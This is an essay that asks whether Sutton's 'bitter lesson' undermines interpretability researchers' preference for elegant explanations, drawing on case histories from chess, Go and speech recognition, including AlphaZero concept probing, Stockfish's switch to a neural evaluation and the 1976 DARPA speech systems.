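# Does the bitter lesson of AI history discredit researchers' taste for elegant explanations?

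## The bitter lesson and the argument from it against explanatory taste

The bitter lesson is the claim, drawn from the history of artificial intelligence, that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of a problem. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), proposed it in a short essay in March 2019. The essay is still highly regarded by people who build and fund AI. The host of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview about Sutton's new company, calls it "the bible of the field".

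Some researchers think the lesson also counts against scientists' taste for elegant explanations. Elegance here means whatever makes an explanation satisfying, usually some mix of simplicity, unity and symmetry. If a liking for tidy ideas misled AI researchers for decades, it may now be misleading those seeking tidy explanations of what large AI models compute.

### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) bases his argument on four observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term and gives them personal satisfaction. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach of scaling up computation through search (trying out many possibilities) and learning (adjusting a program from data or experience). His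 examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers mostly work as if the computing power available to them were fixed. Over a single project that is nearly true, and when it is fixed, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, massively more computation becomes available. A researcher can therefore make a sensible choice on every project and still spend a career on methods that are eventually outperformed. Sutton grants that building in knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle. In practice, he says, time spent on one is time not spent on the other, people become committed to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make extra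 computation harder to use. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote notes on the essay, calls building in expert knowledge "extremely seductive".

Sutton concludes that search and learning seem to be the only two methods that keep improving however much computation they get. He also concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop trying to find simple ways to think about contents such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. In his view, these all belong to an outside world of endless complexity, so researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity.

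Most of Sutton's passage about minds reads as advice to designers. He objects to people building in ideas of space and objects, but allows that learning methods can find good approximations to the world's complexity themselves. He closes by objecting that building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works, so he wants to understand that process. Still, "stop trying to find simple ways to think" is broader than "stop building them in", and a reader who takes the broader wording literally has a reason to distrust any short account of what a trained system contains.

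Sutton does not oppose simplicity either. He describes the search program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 as the "simpler" approach. By his account, the chess researchers who had lost replied that brute-force search was not how people played chess. They had liked their own programs for resembling human thought. If they had cared only about simplicity, they would have preferred the search program.

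### What a neural network is, and what it would be to explain one

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, is built around a neural network. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. The weights are the network's parameters. AlphaZero's network takes in a chess position and outputs a probability for every move and a number that estimates how the game will end. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a version with 20 layers, each of which ends in 16,384 neuron outputs. Those layer sizes imply roughly 22 million parameters.

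No person chooses the parameters. Training sets them, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the procedure. The parameters start at random values. The program plays against itself, and before each move it runs a search, simulating continuations and favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. Then gradient descent, a procedure that nudges every parameter in the direction that most reduces an error score, updates the network. The whole error score is one line:

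l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) and v is the network's forecast of it, so the first term increases with the forecast's error. In the second term, p contains the network's move probabilities and π contains those from the search, so training moves the network's immediate choice towards the result of the longer calculation. The last term keeps the parameters, θ, from growing large, and c sets the strength of this effect. In the 2017 experiments the update ran 700,000 times, each on a batch of 4,096 positions.

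Mechanistic interpretability is the research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this work as guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand and that careful study can uncover. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, for instance that White can capture Black's queen. A circuit is a set of connected parts that researchers believe carries out one task. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes. Researchers test faithfulness by intervening, which means altering or deleting the part in question and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

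### Three things that can be elegant

In AlphaZero's case, "elegant" can describe the learning method, what the trained system has learned, or a person's account of what it has learned.

AlphaZero's method is elegant by almost any standard. Its makers supplied the rules of the game and the procedure above, and they used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. Stockfish, the leading chess program of 2016, scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had written and a chess player could understand, such as material, pawn structure, king safety and possession of both bishops. It also had many special devices, including a separate search to settle pending captures before scoring and several rules for discarding unpromising lines. Stockfish was readable piece by piece but not compact, and AlphaZero overtook it after four hours of training.

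The simplicity of AlphaZero's one-line error score doesn't show that what it learned is orderly, because training on such a score can produce 22 million numbers in any sort of arrangement. McGrath and colleagues looked for order with probes, simple models that they trained to read one property from the network's internal activity. The probes could read many human chess concepts. The best probe for Stockfish's overall score explained more than 75% of the variation in that score across positions. The probes read other concepts poorly or not at all, disproportionately those about pawns, although the researchers suspect that their method handles pawns badly. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) adds that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, and reports work with four top grandmasters on whether people can grasp and apply the concepts behind them. The learned system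 therefore looks only partly orderly in human terms.

An account of AlphaZero might be a single sentence: it evaluates positions by material, mobility and king safety, and it detects threats of checkmate. McGrath and colleagues have evidence for each part of this account, but they warn that probes detect only correlation, so the network may represent something that merely accompanies the human concept. One of their checks shows where another neat summary, "AlphaZero has learned Stockfish's scoring", is false. They looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all twelve where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such captures to its search, while AlphaZero's network seems to account for them already.

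Elegance in one of these places does not guarantee elegance in another. Sutton's examples all concern methods.

### The argument against taste

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott call the field "an attractor for researchers with neat aesthetic tastes". "Neat" is an old nickname for AI researchers who wanted clean, principled systems, while those content with whatever worked, including the early neural network researchers, were called "scruffies". Hendrycks and Hiscott say that people who go into AI tend to be mathematically inclined, so the ideal of a complete mechanistic explanation attracts them.

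That is a diagnosis of motive, and a motive cannot make an explanation false. Hendrycks and Hiscott rest their case against the field mainly on other grounds: a decade of results that they consider disappointing, the behaviour of complex systems in general, and the improbability of squeezing a terabyte-sized model into a paragraph. Taste comes in to explain why people carry on regardless. They do not cite Sutton. Put his history together with their diagnosis, though, and the result is an argument against taste itself:

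1. AI researchers favoured designs that they found satisfying.
2. Those designs lost to general methods that used more computation.
3. So researchers' satisfaction was a poor guide to good designs.
4. The same taste now decides which accounts of trained networks researchers accept.
5. So that taste deserves little weight when researchers judge such accounts.

The historical record has to show whether satisfying designs did lose, and how regularly. The claim about what researchers accept today has some support from within the field. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) finds no unified way to evaluate results, so findings rest on human interpretation. It lists distinguishing real mechanisms from "human-imposed narratives" among the main challenges. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* likewise describes a largely qualitative science that relies on human judgement. *Evaluating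 Explanations* (2025) goes further by proposing simplicity and unification as explicit standards for judging explanations, partly on the philosophical ground that simplicity can be evidence of truth. It notes that nobody has yet settled how to measure simplicity in this setting. This evidence shows that taste has influence, but not that it decides what researchers accept, since they also run interventions, and the results can contradict the explanations they favour.

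The weakest phrase in the argument is "the same taste". The losing chess researchers, as Sutton portrays them, wanted programs that played as people do. Interpretability researchers who prize a short, unified account want something else, and it is not obvious that the failure of the first preference discredits the second. Researchers can also favour the lesson as a matter of taste. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post by a researcher who wants to train AI assistants to do the interpreting, recommends the approach partly "on a more aesthetic note", because it feels most aligned with the bitter lesson. The lesson is itself a neat explanation that covers seventy years in one sentence, so anyone who distrusts all neat explanations would have to distrust it too. *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, expresses amazement that human ingenuity should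 give way to "so simple a principle".

### From designing to explaining, and from working to being true

Even if we grant its premises, the argument has two gaps. It goes from Sutton's evidence about people who were building systems to a conclusion about people who are explaining them. It also goes from evidence of what worked to a conclusion about what to believe.

The published debate has mostly dealt with the easier case of interpretability as a source of better designs, where Sutton's lesson plainly applies. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) reports that he often meets the sceptical argument that improvements inspired by interpretability will be highly customised, so scaling will overtake them like every other customised design. Potts denies that they need to be customised. His example is the way Transformers, the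 networks behind current language models, keep track of word order. Researchers studied what the early scheme did badly and replaced it with schemes that scaled better, which helped to make very long inputs possible. The interpretability company Goodfire defends its own work similarly, saying that it guides training by understanding what a model learns and does not hard-wire human heuristics. Both replies leave open whether the lesson counts against explanations that nobody intends to use in building a system.

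The bitter lesson might discredit the taste for elegant explanations, depending on why hand-built designs lost. Sutton offers two reasons. The first is that computation became cheap while researchers' time did not. That would have been enough for hand-built designs to lose even if the inside of a trained network were perfectly orderly, so it gives no grounds to doubt an orderly account of one. The second is that the world is too complicated for any hand-made list to capture. If so, a network that has mastered some part of the world has presumably absorbed much of that complexity, and a short account will leave most of it out. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that for the computations inside neural networks "no succinct or human-comprehensible description may exist". Hand-built designs would have lost in either case, so researchers can't settle the question from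 the record of which programs won and have to look inside the networks.

The gap between what works and what is true is at least as wide. A design succeeds if the program wins, while an explanation has to be faithful to what it describes. A losing program can contain true beliefs. Stockfish's defeat did not refute the value of having both bishops, and McGrath and colleagues could recover much of Stockfish's scoring from the program that beat it. Human chess knowledge was therefore a fair partial description of the winner, even though the program built with it lost. Some interpretability researchers have narrowed this gap by changing their aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems on which the team can measure progress with test tasks. If the only question is whether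 a tool helps with a task, a record of what has worked before is relevant evidence. It is harder to say how much weight taste should have for someone who wants to know what a network is really doing.

An explanation can also be true and still be a poor guide to behaviour. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine trained like AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, showed by intervention that its network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, even without search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then read off the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but later layers,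 which favour safe play, overrode it. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The neat explanation that the network looks ahead was correct about the mechanism, but anyone who used it to predict the final move in these puzzles would have been wrong.

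## Case histories from chess and Go

Chess and Go are two of Sutton's four examples, and both are well documented. Designers published how their programs worked, the programs played each other for scores, and researchers have since looked inside one of the winners. We can also ask whether each losing program was elegant or only human-like, a distinction Sutton does not draw.

### Early chess programs

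A traditional chess program consists of a search and an evaluation function. The search lists the legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then the answers to those replies, and so builds a tree of possible continuations. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so the tree soon becomes enormous and the search has to stop well before the end of the game. At that point the evaluation function turns each position into a number. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum of features, like Stockfish's:

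score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures one feature, and each w sets how much that feature counts. The program passes the scores back up the tree, taking the highest score on its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the lowest on theirs. Most strong programs add a shortcut called alpha-beta. Suppose one move guarantees a score of +1. If the program then finds one reply to a second move that lowers the score to −3, it drops the second move without checking the other replies.

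Early designers wanted to put human judgement into the search as well as the evaluation. A "Type B" program examines only the few moves that look promising, as a strong player does. Garry Kasparov, in comments to *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, describes this as the human-like approach that Claude Shannon and Alan Turing dreamt of. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, credits a human champion with examining two positions a second, against 200 million for the machine that finally won. Human players must therefore be very good at choosing which positions to examine, which helps explain the idea's appeal.

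Selective chess programs, which examined only the moves that looked promising, could lose a game by overlooking one good reply. By the late 1970s, programs that examined every move to a modest depth had overtaken them, and these kept improving as computers got faster. *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program* (Fogel, Hays and colleagues, 2004) attributes five decades of steady progress in computer chess mainly to faster hardware and straightforward software optimisation.

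The selective programs were based on a neat idea, which was to examine only promising moves. The programs themselves were untidy because nobody had a compact statement of what makes a move promising, so designers wrote lists of rules instead.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which had 480 purpose-built chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by three of the machine's builders, reports that it averaged 126 million positions a second during the match in searches longer than a minute. The often-quoted figure of 200 million was typical of quiet positions. In three minutes the machine could examine every sequence of moves to a depth of about 12 plies (a ply is one move by one player).

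The team gave up about two plies of that depth, however, so that the machine could look much further along forcing lines. They did this after an earlier machine lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly searched deeper than it had, so a human habit influenced even the search.

The evaluation function contained far more human knowledge. It had over 8,000 features, up from about 6,400 in the version that lost 4–2 to Kasparov in 1996. The team added many of them after seeing specific problems in the Kasparov games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Nielsen gives the example of a rook standing behind its own pawn. The rook usually gets little credit for this position, but Deep Blue gave it about half the credit it would get on an open file if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn. The builders considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997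 match.

Between the two matches, Campbell and colleagues judged the search good enough and spent most of their time on evaluation. The team's design slides for the Hot Chips conference listed chip speed as secondary and set the aim of including every evaluation term from chess books. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) also described speed as important but secondary.

Deep Blue contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. Sutton presents this match as a defeat for such knowledge, but Nielsen's description of Deep Blue as a hybrid is more accurate. The match doesn't show how much each ingredient contributed, because the team had also more than doubled the number of chips, and six games with a one-point margin are thin evidence. An earlier prototype gives a better indication, because the team gave up speed to add human knowledge to it. Its chips could not recognise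 bishops of opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely. The team added a software patch to detect them, and kept it even though it slowed the whole machine and caused errors in the search.

Deep Blue was also untidy. Campbell and colleagues complain of an "embarrassment of riches", with so many features that it became difficult to set their relative weights. Sutton's word "simpler" describes the principle of deep search much better than the machine itself.

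### Go, from pattern libraries to self-play

Go was harder for the traditional design. A position has around 250 legal moves, and nobody could write a good evaluation function. Counting pieces is very informative in chess, but a Go stone's worth depends on whether the group around it will survive, which may not become clear for a hundred moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, states that no scientist found successful heuristics for Go.

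Programs such as The Many Faces of Go and GNU Go relied on libraries of local patterns, rules of thumb about territory, and small separate searches to decide whether a group could escape capture. The approach was satisfying because it used Go players' vocabulary and let a designer trace a bad move to the rule behind it. These programs never got beyond amateur club level. Their parts were human-like, but the programs were hard to call elegant, since they grew by accumulating patterns and exceptions.

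Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in his program Crazy Stone in 2006, did without an evaluation function. It repeats a short cycle thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves that have done well so far or that the program has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a new position, play the rest of the game with random or nearly random moves.
3. Add the result to the record of every move along the path.

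The program then plays the move it has tried most often. A single random game is almost useless for judging a position, but the average result of thousands is a usable guide, and calculating it requires little knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Within a few years, such programs were playing at a strong amateur level.

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks trained on a database of human games and then through play against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but that the 37th move of the second game convinced him it was creative.

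Human games had helped AlphaGo get started, but AlphaGo Zero, a year later, used none. It learned by self-play from a random start, essentially as described for AlphaZero, with the network learning to predict the search's moves and the results of the games. Because the search looks ahead, its moves tend to be better than those the network would pick without it, so the network can keep learning from them. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee, which showed that human games were not necessary.

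AlphaGo Zero kept one elegant idea, the symmetry of the Go board. Rotating or reflecting the board does not affect the rules, so every position has eight equivalent forms. The program used this symmetry to multiply its training data by eight and to average out biases during search. Its successor, AlphaZero, did not use the symmetry because chess lacks it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against an AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of updates.

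This is the closest either game comes to testing an elegant idea rather than a human-like one. The symmetry is exact, true and simple to state, and Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. The result suggests that enough training can make up for leaving the symmetry out. But there is no sign that the symmetry had misled anyone, and the opponent was not the strongest AlphaGo Zero, which had trained more than four times as long. Both programs also kept another tidy assumption by using a network that applies the same pattern detectors across the whole board.

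### AlphaZero, Stockfish and the end of handwritten evaluation

In 2017 Stockfish still had Deep Blue's basic design, alpha-beta search with a handwritten evaluation function. AlphaZero replaced both parts. It used Monte Carlo tree search, the method from Go programs, but a neural network's estimate of the result at each new position replaced the random playouts.

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero and Stockfish three hours each per game, plus 15 seconds a move. In 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, for 57% of the points. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. According to chess24, Stockfish outscored AlphaZero only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time or less.

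Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach", and Kasparov thought it came close to the early designers' Type B program. If so, the early designers were right about how a chess program could search. Their mistake was trying to write by hand the judgement that such a search needs. AlphaZero learned that judgement in nine hours on some 5,000 specialised processors, which nobody had in 1997. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program built on AlphaZero's approach at that time.

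AlphaZero changed the search and the evaluation together, so its victory doesn't show which mattered more. Stockfish's later history comes closer to separating them. On 6 August 2020 its developers added a small neural network that could replace the handwritten formula, and left alpha-beta search in place. As Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, they trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. It roughly halved the search speed, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, but made the program at least 80 Elo points stronger. (On the Elo rating scale, a player with a 100-point lead can expect about 64% of the points.)

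At first, Stockfish kept the formula and used the network only in positions where material was roughly balanced. The Chessprogramming wiki credits this combination with another 20 Elo points. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers puts the total gain over the previous release at about 130 points. The developers kept the formula for nearly three more years, partly because they hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. That produced nothing, and in July 2023 they removed the formula, which made up about a quarter of the code, from the development version. Their note, reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), describes it as "probably the best of its class" but no longer important for the program's strength. *SF wiki exploration* quotes Stockfish's documentation as rating the formula about 250 Elo points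 weaker than the network. At that gap, the weaker side can expect to score about 20%.

This case supports Sutton's argument well. With the same kind of search on the same kind of processor, a learned evaluation beat the best handwritten one, and adding the handwritten knowledge back eventually gained nothing. However, people also wrote much of the search, including its rules for skipping unpromising lines. The first networks also probably learned a good deal from the handwritten evaluation, since the searches that scored their training positions would have relied on it.

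Stockfish's classical evaluation formula was hardly elegant, because developers kept terms that won test games, whether or not they fitted together. Users disagreed about whether it was human-like. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (syzygy and amchess, 2023), one poster calls its play typical of a computer, while the other sees in its terms the positional principles of the nineteenth-century champion Wilhelm Steinitz. None of the losing programs in either game contained a short, unified theory of good play, so their defeats count against researchers' taste for writing out their own concepts at length, rather than against a taste for elegance.

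No leading program in either game now relies on a handwritten evaluation. Stockfish's developers removed theirs in version 16.1. Leela Chess Zero uses AlphaZero's design, and the strongest Go programs are based on AlphaGo Zero. Developers have since added back a little human knowledge. KataGo, a widely used open-source Go program, gives its network a few inputs computed by handwritten code, such as whether a group has only one or two adjacent empty points left.

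### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

After AlphaZero had won, researchers could check whether its network contained any of the concepts used by the programs it beat. McGrath and colleagues, whose probes the previous section introduced, defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. They took the published components of Stockfish's handwritten evaluation and added 116 concepts of their own, such as pins, forks and details of pawn structure. They drew their positions from 100,000 human games.

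For every concept, at every layer and at many stages of training, McGrath and colleagues fitted a probe of the form w·z + b, where z holds the layer's outputs. The fitting penalised the total size of the weights w, which pushes most of them to zero. Each probe could therefore use only a small share of the outputs, which limited how much of the concept it could compute itself. The researchers tested the probes on positions not used in fitting. They also compared them with probes that read the raw board, to show what the network's computation had added, and with probes trained to predict random numbers, to show that the method would not find patterns where there were none.

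Many concepts were much easier to read from the network than from the board. They began to appear after about 32,000 of the million training updates, around when AlphaZero's choice of openings also changed quickly. Early in training, material was the main predictor of the network's forecasts, and king safety and mobility became important much later. The probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network was looking at least one move ahead before any search began. A second training run gave similar results. In the journal version of the study, McGrath and colleagues point out that AlphaZero was never trained on human games and that nothing in its training rewarded human-like play.

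Information about threats and material was easiest to read in the network's early layers and much harder to read in later ones, which had either discarded it after use or recoded it in a form that a simple probe misses. This complicates any neat summary of the network, because a list of concepts taken from the last layer alone would have left out some of the most familiar ones.

### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

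A list written by people can only turn up concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started instead from AlphaZero's own choices. In each position its search produces a preferred continuation and several rejected ones. If some concept explains the preference, then some direction in the network's activity should be stronger along the preferred line. They therefore looked for the vector v with the smallest total weight that satisfied

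v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity on the preferred line and z⁻ its activity on a rejected one. To check the method they tried it on known strategic themes. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the earlier preprint, reports that strengthening the vector for a theme improved AlphaZero's own results on puzzles about that theme. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the vector affects the choice of move.

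Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that could be reconstructed better from activity in AlphaZero's games than from activity in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They attempted one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for that set, and then attempted a new set on the same concepts. Each set had four puzzles per concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

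| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have tested that, but the study made such a comparison only for the weaker versions of AlphaZero.

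In an opening position that illustrates one of the concepts, a grandmaster put the bishop on its natural square straight away. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move creates a weakness that lets White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four. The players never saw a description of the concept. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactical weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, but warn that their wording may not capture its depth.

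This is more encouraging for people who hope to learn from such a system than for those who want a short account of it. Studying examples seems to have taught the players part of what AlphaZero had learned, but nobody has stated the idea compactly. The filters had also removed nearly all the candidates beforehand, so the scores give little indication of how much of AlphaZero a person could understand.

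### What games can settle

Much of this history depends on chess and Go having exact rules. A program can simulate any continuation perfectly and generate as much practice as its owners can pay for, so search and self-play work unusually well. Exact rules also help researchers who study a program's internal workings. They can compute whether a queen is under attack in any position, which gives them a reliable target for a probe. Whether AI problems in general resemble games is a separate dispute.

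Chess and Go also have clear winners, which helps researchers compare designs but not judge explanations of why a design won. Stockfish's replacement of its handwritten formula is about as clean a comparison as the history of AI offers, and the handwritten formula did worse.

Nobody has tested a compact theory of play in either game. A direct test would write down the concepts found inside AlphaZero, build a player from that description alone, and measure how much of AlphaZero's strength it recovers. Neither study attempted this. If a short description recovered most of the strength, that would be good evidence for the taste for elegant explanations, at least in chess. If the description needed thousands of entries, like Deep Blue's evaluation, that would favour Sutton's view that the contents of such systems are irreducibly complex.

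## Case histories from speech, language and vision

Some of the losing methods in speech recognition, machine translation and computer vision were based on short, unified theories, unlike those in chess and Go. Some of the winning methods were too, so these fields are a better test of the taste for elegance.

### The DARPA speech programme

In 1971 the US defence research agency now called DARPA started a five-year programme on machines that understand connected speech. A system had to accept sentences from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and an artificial grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of them. It could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) recalls that a study group under the AI pioneer Allen Newell wanted systems to draw on six levels of knowledge, from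 acoustics to meaning.

Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, followed that recommendation closely. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, published in 1980 by its builders Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, described a set of independent programs, each with one kind of expertise, such as proposing words or parsing phrases. The programs communicated by posting guesses in a shared database called the blackboard. One might post that a stretch of sound was either "till" or "tell", and another that the next words were "Bob rings" or "Bob brings". The system rated guesses as more credible when they fitted together, and a scheduler gave computing time to the most promising ones.

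Harpy, from the same university, used the same vocabulary, grammar and first stage of signal processing. But it combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how sounds change between words in advance, into a single network of 15,000 nodes. This took 13 hours of computing. Each path through the network represented one pronunciation of one permitted sentence. Harpy worked through a recording from left to right, keeping only the paths that scored close to the best so far.

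Erman and colleagues report the results from September 1976. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allowed next, so a higher number means a harder task. HWIM and SDC came from two other contractors.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
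| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets. The different grammars make most of these comparisons unfair, but Erman and colleagues say that Harpy and Hearsay-II are directly comparable. They suggest three reasons for Harpy's greater accuracy. It was efficient enough to search more possibilities, so it was less likely to discard the right one early. It had better rules for how sounds change where words meet. Its builders had also tested and tuned it far more, partly because each run took little computing time. The first reason fits Sutton's argument, but the second depends on hand-written linguistic knowledge.

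Sutton's account of this competition doesn't fit the record well. He describes it as a victory for statistical methods, based on hidden Markov models and much more computation, over methods that used knowledge of words and speech sounds. Harpy contained a great deal of such knowledge, and it used a third of Hearsay-II's computation per second of speech. Dragon, also from Carnegie Mellon, did use hidden Markov models. Its designer, Baker, reports in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975) that a simplified version got 49% of 102 utterances entirely right, on vocabularies of at most 194 words. Bruce Lowerre then designed Harpy after comparing Dragon with an earlier version of Hearsay. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), says he kept a network like Dragon's but removed the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

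Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, remembered it differently. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), he ranks Dragon as clearly the best of the programme's systems and Harpy second. He gives no scores, and the published scores don't support his ranking, but he was right about which approach was more promising.

### Hidden Markov models and their successors

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, roughly the sounds the speaker is making. Each state depends only on the one before it and produces a noisy acoustic signal. The recogniser infers the states from the signal.

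Take the words "say" and "ace", which contain the same two sounds in opposite orders. Suppose that the recogniser can tell only a hiss from a hum. The S sound comes across as a hiss with probability 0.9 and as a hum with probability 0.1, while the AY sound gives a hiss with probability 0.2 and a hum with probability 0.8. At each step the first sound of the word continues with probability 0.6 or gives way to the second with probability 0.4, and the second sound then lasts to the end. The recording is hiss, hiss, hum. For "say", the change of sound could come at the third step or the second:

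S, S, AY: 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9) × (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.156

S, AY, AY: 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.058

The best path for "ace" scores only 0.007, so "say" fits the recording about 22 times better. The recogniser also allows for how likely each word was in the first place. If the conversation is about cards and "ace" is ten times as likely as "say", then "say" still wins, by about two to one. IBM wrote the whole procedure as

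Ŵ = arg max P(A|W) P(W)

which means choosing the words W that give the largest product of two numbers: the probability of the sound A given those words, and the probability of the words themselves. A training algorithm estimates the first kind of probability from recordings, so nobody has to mark by hand where each sound begins.

Dragon found the best path by applying a single rule repeatedly. For each state at each moment, it took the best score of every possible preceding state, multiplied it by the probabilities of the move and of the sound, and kept the largest result. Baker points out that this rule and a second one, which traces the best path backwards, represent the entire recognition process. By any ordinary standard, that is more elegant than Hearsay-II's collection of specialists. Hearsay-II appealed to people because it resembled a mind. Erman and colleagues quote a psychologist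 who said that it fulfilled his intuitions about the general form of cognition. Huang and colleagues, two of whom worked on these systems, contrast Hearsay's many modules with the "single, relatively simple modeling principle" behind Dragon, Harpy and their successors. Anyone who chose a system in 1976 for its simplicity and unity would have backed the right line of research.

The IBM group, which later hired Baker, needed the probability of each string of words. The linguist Stan Petrick promised to "just make a little grammar", but it never appeared. The group instead used trigrams, predicting each word from the two before it by counting three-word sequences in a large body of text. Jelinek recalls that his team considered trigrams crude and was "sure" a proper grammatical approach would be better. Adding parts of speech did not help. Decision trees, a more sophisticated way of grouping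 contexts, helped a little, but not enough to justify the complication.

Linguists objected that no Markov model could describe a language, and they were right. Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* gives a version of Noam Chomsky's argument. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb has to agree with "she" however many times the speaker repeats "ever", so a model that uses only a fixed number of previous words will fail once "she" is further back than that. Huang and colleagues reply that the designer of a hidden Markov model is choosing an approximation and need not assume anything about what language is. The model could therefore outperform its rivals without describing language correctly.

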